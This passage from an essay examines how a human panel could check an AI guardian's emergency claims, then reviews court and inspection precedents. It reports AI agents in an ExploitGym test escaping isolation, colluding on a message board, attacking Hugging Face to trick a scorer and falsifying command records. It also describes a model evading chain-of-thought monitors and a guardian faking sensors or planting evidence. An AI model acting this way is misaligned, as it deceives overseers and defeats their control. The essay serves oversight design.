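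Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston (2014), in *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification*, applied the idea to disarmament. Suppose a country promises to dismantle 100 warheads. Inspectors want to know that the objects it hands over are real, but the country, the host, will not let them learn how its warheads work. The protocol runs roughly as follows:

1. The inspectors pick a warhead from a missile on active duty to serve as a reference. The host is unlikely to keep fakes on its missiles, where they would be useless.
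2. The host prepares two identical sets of detectors in secret. Each detector will count neutrons, and the host gives it a starting count. Where 700 neutrons should pass through a real warhead, the host starts the detector at 300. Where 450 should pass, it starts at 550.
3. The inspectors choose at random which set goes behind the reference and which goes behind the object they are testing.
4. A machine fires the same number of neutrons through both objects from the same angle.
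5. The inspectors read the totals. If both objects are real, every detector shows about 1,000.

If a fake let 800 neutrons through where a real warhead lets through 700, that detector would show about 1,100. Random variation in a count of 1,000 is typically about 32, so the difference would stand out, especially if several detectors were wrong. With a real warhead, the inspectors see only counts near 1,000, which they could have predicted before they arrived. The host also randomises the starting counts so that the variation in the totals reveals nothing about the design.

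A host that wanted to pass off a fake could prepare one set of detectors to suit the real warhead and the other to suit the fake. But the inspectors decide which set goes where, so the trick fails half the time. If they repeat the test seven times with fresh detectors, the host has less than a 1% chance of passing every time. Making both sets suit the fake would not help, because the real warhead would then give the wrong totals.

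Glaser, Barak and Goldston tested the idea in computer simulations of a non-nuclear object. In 2016, Sébastien Philippe and colleagues demonstrated it physically with arrangements of metal cubes. Neither test shows how the idea would work with real warheads and someone determined to cheat.

The protocol shows that two objects match, but not that either would explode, and it requires a reference that the inspectors trust. For smallpox, a panel could in principle get one, because two laboratories, in the United States and Russia, hold official stocks. A laboratory could then report whether a seized sample matched, without telling the panel anything about the virus's genes. This would not work for a newly engineered organism, because no reference sample would exist.

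A more general method relies on a result from the 1980s. Cryptographers showed that, under standard assumptions about encryption, if a computer can check a piece of evidence, whoever holds it can prove that it passes the check without revealing it. The guardian could therefore commit to an encrypted copy of the sequence and prove that a published program rates the sequence as dangerous. SecureDNA, a free service that screens orders for synthetic DNA, already uses cryptography in a related way, to compare an order with a list of known hazards while keeping both private.

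For a new virus, this would take a program that could predict from a genetic sequence how easily the virus would spread and how many people it would kill. Virologists have no program they would trust with this decision. If they had one, publishing it would be dangerous, because anybody could use it to search for worse sequences. Somebody would also have to confirm that the encrypted sequence belonged to the virus in the group's freezer and was not a dangerous sequence the guardian had designed itself. That takes a physical sample and a laboratory that can be trusted to keep the result secret.

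### What outsiders can observe about different threats

The table applies these lessons to five kinds of emergency claim. It assumes that outsiders have their own instruments, because data from instruments the guardian runs raise further problems.

| Threat | What can be observed | By whom | How fast | What remains a forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural object, such as an asteroid | Its position and movement | Observatories around the world | Days to confirm that it exists; weeks or months to settle its path | Whether it will hit, until the path is clear; how much damage it would do |
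| State weapons programme | Test explosions, large facilities, materials at sites open to inspection | Member states of a monitoring network, satellite operators, inspectors | About an hour for first data on a test explosion; months or years for hidden work, as in Iraq | Whether the state will finish the weapon and use it |
| Covert group | Samples, equipment and purchases, once someone has an address | Police, inspectors with a right of entry, independent laboratories | Hours or days after getting the address | Whether the group intends to attack, when, and whether it would succeed |
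| Rival AI project | Large data centres, chip purchases, power use; the system's behaviour, if its developer allows tests | Satellite operators, governments, outside evaluators | Days for a large site; weeks or longer for tests | What the system could do outside the tests, and whether it would |
| Predicted future event | The data behind the prediction, and any early signs | Anyone with access to the same data | Not until signs appear | Almost the entire claim |

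For threats further down the table, outsiders generally depend more on the guardian to tell them where to look, and more of the claim is about what somebody will do later. How easily outsiders can check a threat depends on its secrecy as well as its size. For example, satellite pictures might show a rival AI project filling several buildings, but they would not show what it was training.

In the pathogen case, the guardian says that a covert group has an engineered virus in a certain freezer. Inspectors can test within a day or two whether the virus is there. The guardian's forecasts of how deadly the virus would be and when the group would release it are harder to test. Animal experiments might help show how it spreads, but they would take weeks and need a very secure laboratory.

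Finding a suspicious virus in the freezer is stronger evidence of a real emergency when such finds are rare in false alarms. Suppose inspectors would find a suspicious live virus in 90% of genuine cases and 5% of false alarms. The less reliable guardian's alarms have an 8.8% chance of being genuine, and a find would raise that chance to about 63%. But if its false alarms tended to involve vaccine laboratories, and half of those held such a virus, a find would raise the chance only to about 15%. The panel should therefore have the sample sequenced to see whether it is the organism the guardian described.

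An empty freezer would not always justify refusal, because the group might have moved the virus the night before. If innocent freezers hold a suspicious virus 5% of the time, finding nothing lowers the chance of a genuine alarm to about 1% for the less reliable guardian. For the more reliable one, the chance falls from 49% to about 9.2%, just above the earlier 9.1% threshold for consent.

A charter could let the panel authorise a search of one building before it decides on anything wider. A mistaken search of one laboratory does fairly little harm, so weak evidence could be enough to justify searching. But a search may warn the rest of the group or push it into acting early. The panel would also have to consider whether the guardian had planted the virus itself, which it might be able to do if it had its own robots. Suppliers' records from before the alarm would help rule this out, if the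 suppliers kept copies that the guardian could not alter.

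## Evidence held by the guardian: sensors, logs and reasoning

If a guardian has planted a virus, suppliers' own order records can contradict its account. For many threats, though, only the guardian has records. It runs the sensors, stores their data and interprets the readings. A panel that studies this evidence may be learning about the threat, or only about what the guardian has chosen to show.

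### The diamond and the camera

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) uses an imaginary building called the SmartVault, which protects a diamond, to explain the difficulty. The building has so many sensors, locks and other devices that people need an AI system to operate it. The developers train a model to predict what the cameras will show after any series of actions. A planning program then looks for a series that ends with the diamond still in view, and people approve the plan if the predicted video looks right.

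The program searches for plans that lead to a good video rather than a safe diamond, so it might find one in which a thief takes the diamond and leaves a picture of it in front of the lens. To predict that video, the model may have to represent the theft internally, even though the video doesn't show it. Christiano and colleagues call such information latent knowledge and ask how developers could train a model to report it.

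An obvious method is to train the model to answer questions using cases simple enough for people to know the right answers, but two ways of answering would fit this training equally well. The model could say what it predicts will happen to the diamond, or it could say what a person watching the video would believe. The answers differ only when the person would be fooled, and a person who is fooled will mark the wrong answer as correct. The Alignment Research Center, whose approach the three were presenting, thought that giving people more time or AI assistance was unlikely to solve this, because some tricks would still fool them.

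A false alarm would reverse the example, with the video showing a theft that never happened. If the guardian had learned to say what people would believe, it would confirm that the pathogen was real whenever its evidence was good enough to convince the panel. Asking for its honest opinion would then add nothing to the evidence. Such a guardian might also stay silent about a real threat that no human would recognise. Christiano and colleagues wanted a method that would work even in the worst case, so their argument shows only that ordinary training might not prevent a guardian from learning to answer this way.

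Giving people the complete video may not help either. *Some hacky ELK ideas* points out that they, unlike the model, do not know which signs of tampering to look for.

### Several sensors in the same hands

Developers might hope to catch tampering by taking several measurements of the same thing. Fabien Roger and colleagues tested this in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023), using four sets of text examples, one of them based on a simplified vault. Each example came with several measurements of whether some outcome had occurred. When every measurement was positive, either the outcome had occurred or something had interfered with the measurements. A detection method had to tell these cases apart, with reliable labels only for the easier examples.

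The best methods beat simple baselines on most of the four datasets but did not detect tampering perfectly. The examples were also ready-made, so Roger and colleagues recommended that later researchers train a system to take actions, and that they measure success more directly. That setup would be closer to a guardian that had learned to tamper.

Without a reliable detector, a panel gains less from extra sensors than it might expect. Suppose an instrument confirms the threat in 90% of genuine cases and 5% of false alarms. A positive reading then raises the less reliable guardian's chance of being right from 8.8% to about 63%, as in the freezer example. If the guardian also fakes a positive reading in one out of ten false alarms, the chance rises to only 37%. If it fakes one in half of them, the chance rises to only 14%.

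Adding instruments that the guardian can fake just as easily doesn't solve this. If the guardian would fake them all at once in one out of ten false alarms, then even a thousand instruments that agree cannot raise the chance that the emergency is real above 49%, though a single instrument that it cannot fake could.

### Reading the guardian's reasoning

Many AI models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. A panel could read the guardian's chain of thought or have another system search it. They might find that the guardian had considered an innocent explanation and dropped it without a good reason, or that an alarming figure in its report began as a guess.

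A chain of thought can also reveal whether a system knew it was doing something wrong. In the attack on Hugging Face described below, one AI agent wrote that attacking outside infrastructure went beyond its task, but that it should continue because the task was impossible and its peers were attacking anyway. The agent's commands alone could not have revealed this reasoning.

An incriminating passage in the guardian's written reasoning is therefore strong evidence of dishonesty, but the absence of one is much weaker evidence of honesty, because a model may not write down everything that affects its answer. Suppose the written reasoning would expose 60% of the less reliable guardian's false alarms and would never cast doubt on a genuine one. Finding nothing incriminating would then raise the probability that an alarm is genuine from 8.8% to 19%. If the reasoning exposed only 20% of false alarms,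 the probability would rise to just under 11%.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September, reports that the model is less monitorable than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra is better at controlling what it writes in its chain of thought and less likely to include incriminating information there. When OpenAI instructed it to avoid detection, it sometimes succeeded. According to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, the more detailed model card calls the decrease substantial.

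OpenAI adds that these findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade its monitors. It found no sign of messages hidden in ordinary-looking text, and in its other evaluations Astra broke safety and security restrictions less often than Sol did. So a panel reading Astra's reasoning would be reviewing a better-behaved system but would be less likely to notice if it misbehaved. That is a poor trade-off for a guardian, because the panel's task is to catch rare misbehavior.

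Later systems may leave reviewers even less reasoning to read. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new, more efficient AI architecture* (2026) says experts were alarmed by Astra's "looped" processing, in which a model passes information through the same layers repeatedly and can do more work without writing anything. They were less worried about Astra itself than about other companies extending the technique until people could no longer read any of the steps. Daniel Kokotajlo, who used to work on governance at OpenAI, urged the company to lead work on an industry standard for readable reasoning.

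OpenAI concludes that developers need ways to audit a model beyond reading its chain of thought. One option is to examine the model's internal workings. Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* returns to the diamond example and looks for why the model expects the cameras to show the diamond. On ordinary days, the reason is that the diamond stays where it is. If the same prediction has a different internal cause one day, someone should investigate.

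This approach could cast doubt on the genuine alarms that matter most, because a new kind of plague might also produce unusual activity inside the guardian. To use it, the panel would need access to the guardian's internals and a tool that people had tested on cases where they already knew the truth, which raises the problem of the labels again.

### Reconstructing the attack on Hugging Face

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, is the best recent test of how quickly people can work out what AI systems did and why. OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking ability on a set of tasks called ExploitGym, some of which were impossible to complete as intended. Agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other found a way to communicate, got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems.

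| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the break-in |
|---|---|---|
| 11 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's production systems | 0 |
| 13 July | Hugging Face locks out the remaining agents | 2 |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack | 5 |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds that its own agents were probably responsible | 9 |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses this publicly | 10 |
| 29 July | Outside investigators start work at OpenAI | 18 |
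| 26 August | OpenAI and the investigators publish separate reports | 46 |

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the company used AI agents to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events, and reconstructed the attack in hours instead of days. Commercial AI models had refused to help because their safeguards couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so the company ran a freely available model on its own computers. The company advises others to have such a model tested and ready before an incident, and an emergency panel would benefit from doing the same.

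The log did not show whose agents they were. OpenAI found out only after a security alert on 19 July about suspicious activity in its own systems. According to OpenAI's technical report, its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored with another company. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials after the attack, and that its own investigation had found the same storage account and the name of an OpenAI server. The match was convincing because the two companies had kept their records separately.

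OpenAI also had an earlier warning. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity, and staff traced it to an ExploitGym test in which agents were using a software store as a message board. They decided they didn't need to stop the test. OpenAI had these records two weeks before the break-in, but nobody with the authority to act understood what they meant.

### What the outside investigators could establish

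OpenAI invited in two staff members from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), draws on about 1.2 million entries from the message board and about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning. The investigators found that about 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 had joined the attack.

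Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how OpenAI's automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. The agents could already produce the passwords that counted as solutions, but wrongly thought that the scorer would read their transcripts and fail them for cheating. Earlier accounts gave a different motive. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes Hugging Face's view that the agents wanted to steal the test solutions, and OpenAI's report also says they were looking for solutions.

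The evidence for that motive came from the agents' written reasoning. An AI analyst examined 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour and found that 97 were interested in the scorer and 89 in solutions or other agents' transcripts. It judged the scorer to be the main motive for about 60% and solutions or transcripts for about 30%. Wijk and colleagues had no time to check these classifications in detail and thought the two motives were often hard to separate. An emergency panel would similarly have to judge the motives of a group that holds a virus, but could rarely read the group's private reasoning.

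The investigators spent only six days at OpenAI, which is much closer to the time an emergency might allow than the 46 days in the table, but their understanding changed a great deal over those days. On their first visit, which lasted two days, they worked from about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. They received the fuller set of 1,196, found by a simple search for agents that had used the board, only for their third visit. Until then, Wijk and colleagues had thought "PHASEONE" in the messages was a stage of some project, when it was the name of an agent that was one of the main organisers. A panel with only two days would have had to vote before learning who PHASEONE was.

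More staff and a standing agreement about access could have saved time, but some of the gaps had other causes. Most transcripts were missing a small part of the agent's activity, and individual actions had no timestamps. The investigators could not question the model behind about 95% of the activity, because OpenAI had locked it away. In at least 96 transcripts, agents had falsified the recorded results of some commands. The cases the investigators found were small and obvious tests, but the investigators could not rule out subtler ones.

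The investigators also had far too much material to read, so they relied on copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which used about $400,000 of computing and wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis. Sol had played a minor role in the attack. It made mistakes that the investigators missed for some time, and it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing. The investigators admit that their method would not have been robust if Sol had set out to deceive them.

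The investigators' independence was also limited. OpenAI set the scope of the investigation and could remove non-public information from the report, although the investigators state that it removed nothing important to their conclusions without their saying so. They accepted no payment, but they acknowledge that wanting companies to remain willing to invite outsiders influenced some of their decisions about the text. One commenter on the report's LessWrong page argued that these terms meant the report should not be called independent, and others criticised the investigation's narrow scope and limited access. A panel reviewing the guardian would be in an even weaker position if it depended on the guardian's goodwill for access to further files.

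### What a rule of evidence would have to require

A charter could require evidence to meet certain conditions before it counts in favour of an emergency claim. The Hugging Face case suggests three conditions, each of which would slow the panel down or make it miss some real threats.

People outside the guardian's control should run at least some of the sensors and keep the readings. For a biological threat, the sources might include hospital laboratories, sewage monitoring and the order records of companies that make DNA. Separate ownership does not protect the readings if the guardian can break in over a network. The agents in July gained administrator access to parts of OpenAI's infrastructure, and a superintelligence would presumably be better at gaining such access. Keeping some instruments off any network would make tampering harder, but somebody would then have to travel to read them.

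The greater drawback is limited coverage, since outsiders lack the resources to watch everything the guardian watches. Suppose their instruments would pick up 60% of genuine threats and give a false positive in 5% of false alarms. If they detect nothing, the chance that the more reliable guardian is right falls from 49% to about 29%, still well above the earlier 9.1% threshold for consent. A panel that always insisted on outside confirmation would refuse these alarms and miss 40% of real emergencies. It might still choose that rule to discourage false claims, but it should take the missed emergencies into account when deciding.

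The guardian could send outside keepers a digital fingerprint of its records every hour, so that the records are fixed before it claims an emergency. A fingerprint is a short code that a computer calculates from a file. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, nobody can alter the file without changing the code. The keepers learn nothing about the contents, but if the guardian later produces the file, they can confirm that it existed when they received the fingerprint and hasn't changed since. A full list of fingerprints would also show whether any files were missing.

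This takes almost no time during the emergency, because the guardian does the work beforehand. But it protects records only from later changes. Fingerprints would have preserved the false results in those 96 transcripts along with the true ones, and a guardian could write false records for months before using them. The panel must also decide how old a record has to be. If it accepts only records made at least a day before the claim, the guardian can't tailor them to the panel's questions, but in a fast-moving emergency the most important evidence may be only a few hours old.

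A panel that sees only the guardian's summary cannot discover what the summary leaves out. If it also has the raw data, it can at least check samples. Wijk and colleagues picked 100 messages at random and tried to trace each to the agent that wrote it. From this sample, they estimated that the agents in their dataset were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board, although they had a record of only a little over 90% of that activity because many transcripts were incomplete. A panel could similarly pick 60 statements from the guardian's summary and compare each with the data. If 5% of the statements were wrong, the panel would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one.

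At twenty minutes each, those 60 comparisons would take four people five hours. They might well take longer, because Wijk and colleagues found that short extracts were hard to interpret without a lot of context. A random sample is also likely to miss a single decisive lie. If one statement in a thousand is false, 60 comparisons have about a 6% chance of including it, so the panel should check the few statements on which the whole case depends as well as a random selection. Some raw data will be too dangerous to share widely, so fewer people will be able to check it.

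The charter could require less evidence when the guardian requests less power. The guardian's own files might be enough to justify a search of one laboratory, while any power lasting more than ten days could require confirmation from records the guardian had never controlled. OpenAI and Hugging Face matched their records nine days after the break-in, but the agents involved had seldom tried to mislead human investigators.

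## How courts and inspectors have reviewed emergency claims

Governments that claim an emergency usually hold most of the evidence, and some have hidden part of it from reviewers. Judges and inspectors have faced this problem for generations, and in several famous cases later evidence shows whether they were right.

### The case for deference

In *Terror in the Balance*, the American legal scholars Posner and Vermeule (2007) argue that judges should review very little of what a government does in an emergency. They want governments to have wide latitude to change policy and restrict liberties, without judges second-guessing security policy or blocking it on constitutional grounds. They reason that the executive can act quickly and secretly and has staff with experience of security threats, while judges have less information and less practice interpreting it. They accept that governments make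 mistakes in emergencies, but doubt that judges can identify them.

*Foolish Deference*, Aziz Huq's review of the book for the Brennan Center for Justice, lists three objections that the book tries to answer: officials panic, elected majorities push the burdens onto minorities, and each emergency leaves the executive permanently stronger. Huq found the replies cogent but accused the book's writers of sleight of hand.

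None of these objections is about lying. A guardian that never panics and has no prejudice might still lie about a pathogen. The argument for deferring to experts is stronger when the expert is a superintelligence, but deferring doesn't protect a reviewer from a dishonest expert. A court that always defers is complete, meaning it accepts every true claim of an emergency, but it isn't sound, because it also accepts false ones.

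### Two courts that deferred

In spring 1942, the American general John DeWitt began ordering everyone of Japanese ancestry to leave the West Coast. The government removed and detained roughly 120,000 people, most of them American citizens. Fred Korematsu, a citizen, stayed in California, and a court convicted him for it. The Supreme Court upheld the conviction six to three in *Korematsu v. United States* (1944). Justice Hugo Black wrote for the majority that the Court could not reject as unfounded the military's judgment that some of these people were disloyal and that nobody could quickly identify them.

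Justice Robert Jackson objected that no court had taken evidence on whether the orders were necessary, so the judges had only DeWitt's untested statement to rely on. He also thought judges could never properly appraise military decisions, because commanders act on information that courts would not admit as evidence and on assumptions they cannot prove. Posner and Vermeule argue from a similar premise that courts should defer, but Jackson concluded that courts should not enforce such orders.

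Justice Frank Murphy needed no secret information to test the army's claim that it had no time for individual hearings. He pointed out that almost four months passed between the attack on Pearl Harbor and the first exclusion order, and nearly eleven before the army removed the last people. British tribunals, he added, had examined about 74,000 Germans and Austrians in six months.

In the early 1980s, the researcher Aiko Herzig-Yoshinaga and the legal historian Peter Irons found documents that the Court had never seen. DeWitt had suggested that people on the coast were signalling to Japanese ships by radio. The Federal Communications Commission, which monitored radio transmissions, had investigated such reports and found nothing to support them. Lawyers in the Justice Department had drafted a footnote warning the Court not to rely on this part of DeWitt's report, but officials weakened it.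 In 1984 a federal judge, Marilyn Hall Patel, vacated Korematsu's conviction because the government had knowingly withheld information from the courts.

Herzig-Yoshinaga also found a surviving copy of DeWitt's original report. In it he wrote that the reason for skipping individual hearings was that nobody could ever tell loyal people from disloyal ones, not that time was short. War Department officials had rewritten the passage and destroyed other copies. An emergency panel should therefore check a claimed deadline along with the rest of the claim.

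The European Court of Human Rights had better reason to defer to the government in *Lawless v. Ireland* (1961). Ireland had detained Gerard Lawless, a suspected member of the Irish Republican Army, without trial for five months in 1957. The European Convention on Human Rights lets a state set some rights aside in a "public emergency threatening the life of the nation". The Court took this to mean an exceptional crisis that affects the whole population and threatens the organised life of the community.

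The court then held unanimously that the Irish government had reasonably inferred such a crisis. A secret army was operating inside the country and attacking across the border, and its violence had risen sharply since the autumn of 1956. The judges also considered the limits on Ireland's powers. Parliament could end the powers, a commission that included two judges could review each detention, and the government offered to release anyone who promised to obey the law.

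The attacks were public, so the judges did not have to rely on the government to know they had happened. They deferred to the government on how serious the attacks were, a smaller concession than the Supreme Court made in 1944. The guardian's panel would have no public attacks to consider, because the guardian intends to act before the first one.

### A commission that rejected an emergency

Army officers seized power in Greece on 21 April 1967 and said they had forestalled a communist takeover. Denmark, Norway, Sweden and the Netherlands complained to the European Commission of Human Rights, which at the time investigated cases before they could reach the Court. In its 1969 report on the Greek Case, the Commission rejected the claim of an emergency by ten votes to five.

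Members of the Commission heard witnesses from both sides, including Panagiotis Kanellopoulos, the prime minister the officers had overthrown. They also examined the government's documents about communist plans and the record of strikes and demonstrations before the coup. They found no proof that an armed takeover was imminent, and some evidence that neither the army nor the police had seriously expected one. Strikes in Greece had not been markedly worse than in many other European countries.

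It helped the Commission that it put the burden of proof on the government and could question people who had recently had access to the same police and military information as the officers. Even so, the investigation took about two years, and when investigators visited to look into torture, Greek officials stopped them from seeing some prisoners.

The Commission could find that no emergency existed, but it had no power to stop the military regime that had declared one. Greece withdrew from the Council of Europe, the organisation behind the Convention, in December 1969, and the regime lasted until 1974.

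### Reviewing the measure instead of the emergency

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Parliament let the British government detain foreign nationals without trial if it suspected them of terrorism but could not deport them. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, reviewed these powers in *A v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2004). Most of the nine judges accepted that there was an emergency. Lord Bingham had misgivings but thought the question was largely a matter of political judgment. But the judges ruled, by eight votes to one, that the detentions were unlawful under the European Convention on Human Rights.

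They reached this result mainly by comparing what the government did with what it said. The government acknowledged that some British citizens posed a similar threat, but it could not detain them under this law. If it could manage those citizens without detention, it needed to explain why it could not manage the foreign suspects in the same way. It also let the foreign suspects go free if they left for another country, and one had gone to France. If the suspects were as dangerous as it claimed, letting them continue their activities from there made little sense.

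Lord Hoffmann went further and denied that there was an emergency. Despite what he called the "fiasco" over intelligence on Iraqi weapons, he accepted that there was credible evidence of terrorist plots. But he thought that terrorism, however deadly, did not threaten Britain's existence as a civil community. His disagreement was over what counts as a threat to the life of a nation, so more information about the plots would not have settled it.

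Later events mostly supported both parts of the majority's ruling. In July 2005, suicide bombers killed 52 people in London. Three of the four had been born in Britain, so the detention law would not have covered them. The European Court agreed in 2009 that there had been an emergency and that the law had unjustifiably discriminated against foreigners.

An emergency panel could use this method without understanding any virology. Suppose the guardian says a group will release a virus within days, but asks for a year of detention powers, or asks to search only its critics' laboratories when others have the same equipment. The panel can assume the threat is real and still ask why these powers would help.

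Narrowing a measure can also make consent reasonable when the panel doubts the alarm. The less reliable guardian's alarm had an 8.8% chance of being genuine, just short of the earlier 9.1% threshold. If narrower powers would halve the harm of a false alarm and still avert 80% of the loss, the threshold would fall to 5.9%, and the panel should grant them even though it should refuse the full request.

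The method works less well against a claimant who plans ahead. British officials' policy was inconsistent because they had to fit it around immigration law and public opinion, but a dishonest guardian could draft a request that fitted its story perfectly. The panel might also be unable to tell whether an honest guardian had a good reason for an odd request, such as leaving one suspect free because he would lead it to the others.

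### Lawyers who see the secret evidence

Some of the evidence in the British detention cases was secret. Since 1997, Britain has had special advocates, who are lawyers with security clearance, to test such evidence in closed hearings that exclude the detainee and his own lawyers. A special advocate can talk freely with the detainee until she reads the secret material. After that, she generally needs permission to communicate with him about the case. She can argue for more disclosure, cross-examine the government's witnesses and point out weaknesses in the evidence.

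This arrangement occasionally catches an error that nobody else outside the government could find. In 2006, a special advocate working on two closed cases noticed that the government had given conflicting accounts of the same false passport. This was partly luck, because if the cases had had different advocates, each would have seen only one account.

The main limit is that the advocate cannot ask the detainee for an explanation. A secret report might place him at a meeting in Leeds on a day when he was in hospital, and he would not know to say so. Special advocates have also found it hard to call their own experts. In 2009, the European Court held that a detainee must learn enough about the allegations to give his advocate effective instructions, and the House of Lords soon applied this to a later system of restrictions on terrorism suspects. The government could then have to choose between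 disclosing more and dropping part of its case.

In the pathogen case, a special advocate with AI assistance could read the guardian's files, which would partly address the concern that some evidence is too dangerous to publish. But the suspects may be the only people who can explain why they ordered a particular piece of DNA, and the panel cannot ask them without revealing the investigation. The advocate would have to guess at innocent explanations, and the guardian may out-argue her by making each one look unlikely.

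### Inspectors in Iraq

In October 2002, American intelligence agencies concluded that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. The following month, the UN Security Council demanded that Iraq give inspectors immediate access to any site. Hans Blix led the search for chemical and biological weapons and missiles, and the International Atomic Energy Agency, under Mohamed ElBaradei, investigated the nuclear claims. The inspectors worked for about sixteen weeks before the UN withdrew them ahead of the American-led invasion of March 2003.

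Inspectors were most successful at checking specific claims. Documents supplied by the United States appeared to show that Iraq had tried to buy uranium from Niger. The Agency compared them with other records and found crude mistakes, including the signature of a foreign minister who had left office more than a decade earlier. ElBaradei announced on 7 March that the documents were not authentic. His inspectors also concluded that aluminium tubes, which American officials had described as parts for enriching uranium, were probably for rockets, as Iraq claimed.

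Blix's team carried out 731 inspections at 411 sites. It found missiles that exceeded the permitted range and a few empty chemical munitions, but no stocks of chemical or biological weapons. Blix later said that searches of sites suggested by intelligence agencies had found something in only three cases, and never weapons of mass destruction. Yet he did not declare Iraq free of them. Iraq could not account for many weapons it once had, and Blix told the Security Council that they might or might not still exist. On 7 March he estimated that resolving the remaining questions would take months.

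Someone confident that the weapons existed could reasonably have still believed it after inspectors found none. Suppose officials had been 90% sure that the weapons existed, and that inspectors had an 80% chance of finding them if they were there. Finding nothing would have lowered the officials' confidence only to 64%. If the inspectors' chance of success had been 95%, that confidence would have fallen to 31%. Officials had reason to doubt the inspectors, because the Agency had missed a large secret nuclear programme in Iraq before the 1991 Gulf War.

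After the invasion, the American-led Iraq Survey Group could search far more freely. In 2004, it reported finding no militarily significant stocks and concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991 and destroyed most of its undeclared chemical weapons that year. It also found that Saddam Hussein hoped to resume some programmes once sanctions ended. In 2005, a presidential commission concluded that the intelligence agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all their pre-war judgments about Iraqi weapons.

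The inspectors had far fewer resources than the American agencies, but they could inspect sites in person. The Niger documents are the most encouraging part of this case for an emergency panel, because outsiders exposed a false claim within weeks of receiving the papers behind it. However, the forgery was clumsy. It named the wrong minister, a mistake that a superintelligence would be unlikely to make.

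### Rulings on facts and rulings on legal power

American courts have recently reviewed several emergency claims by President Trump. Some judges decided whether his account of the facts was true, and others decided only whether the law gave him the power he used.

In September 2025, the Trump administration took control of 200 members of Oregon's National Guard, a part-time military force, to deal with protests in Portland. The law it relied on requires a rebellion, an invasion or that the President be unable to execute federal law with the "regular forces". Judge Karin Immergut blocked the deployment six days after Oregon sued, finding that the President's view of conditions in Portland was "simply untethered to the facts". Two of three appeal judges then sided with the government.

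The appeals panel had relied partly on the government's count of the federal officers it had sent to Portland. Government lawyers had to correct that count after Oregon obtained records for the trial. The full appeals court set the panel's decision aside, and Immergut heard witnesses at a trial in late October.

The Oregon Department of Justice's *Unlawful Federalization of National Guard Troops* gives the state's timeline of the case. Immergut issued a permanent injunction on 7 November, 40 days after the lawsuit began. The President called off the deployment "for now" on 31 December, and in February 2026 the appeals court granted the government's request to dismiss its appeals.

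The Illinois case also began with a dispute over facts. The President called up 300 members of the state's Guard on 4 October 2025 to protect federal staff and property in and around Chicago. A district judge blocked the deployment five days later. She doubted the government's statements, partly because two officials had described arrests without mentioning that grand juries had refused to indict three of the people arrested. Justice Samuel Alito, dissenting in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Trump v. Illinois* (2025), replied that the officials might not have known this. He thought that injuries to more than 30 federal officers and attacks on their vehicles justified the call-up even if the President deserved no special deference.

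The majority avoided the dispute by holding on 23 December that "regular forces" probably meant the military, so the statute probably applied only where the military could legally enforce the law. The government had not identified any authority for the military to do so in Illinois. The majority expressly left open whether courts can review the President's findings of fact.

In its *Trump v. Illinois* supplemental letter brief (2025), the government argued that courts must uphold the President's decision if he made even a "colorable assessment" that the regular forces were not enough. Alito cited *Martin v. Mott* (1827), in which the Court held that the authority to decide whether an emergency has arisen "belongs exclusively to the President". This idea is similar to Schmitt's. Alito added that if the test depends on what the military can do, only the President and those under his command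 are equipped to assess that, because doing so requires surveying all the nation's military needs.

Justice Brett Kavanaugh agreed with the result but worried about crises that nobody can foresee. He imagined a mob quickly gathering to attack judges in a Philadelphia courthouse before regular troops could reach it. He thought that, on the majority's reading, the President presumably could not call up the Guard under this law even then. A strict charter would create the same risk if it withheld a power needed against a new kind of threat.

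The ruling was preliminary. In January 2026, the plaintiffs asked the appeals court to uphold the original order without a full hearing (*Motion seeking summary affirmance and vacatur of partial stay pending appeal*, 2026). Just Security notes that the decision leaves the President two other possible routes, inherent constitutional authority and the Insurrection Act, though its reasoning creates new obstacles to both.

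The tariff cases were even more clearly about legal power. The President had declared emergencies over illegal drugs and trade deficits, and imposed tariffs under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), six of the nine U.S. Supreme Court justices held that the Act does not authorise tariffs, without deciding whether either emergency was real. *A Legal Analysis of the Supreme Court's Tariff Ruling* (Padfield, 2026) quotes the opinion: "We claim no special competence in matters of economics or foreign affairs."

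Lower courts had let the tariffs continue until this decision, which came about a year after the first tariffs (Congressional Research Service, 2026). Refunds have also been slow. According to The National Law Review's *The Government Challenges Broad IEEPA Tariff Refunds*, customs officials had validated nearly $138 billion of an estimated $166 billion in refunds by late October 2026, and an appeal over the refund orders was still pending.

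After its defeat, the administration imposed a 10% tariff under a different law, Section 122 of the Trade Act of 1974. Mondaq's *Tariff Recovery Litigation* reports that a divided trade court ruled against this tariff in May 2026. The law requires "large and serious" balance-of-payments deficits, and the majority thought the trade and related deficits the administration cited were not what Congress had meant in 1974. An appeals court suspended the ruling, saying it "may be incorrect".

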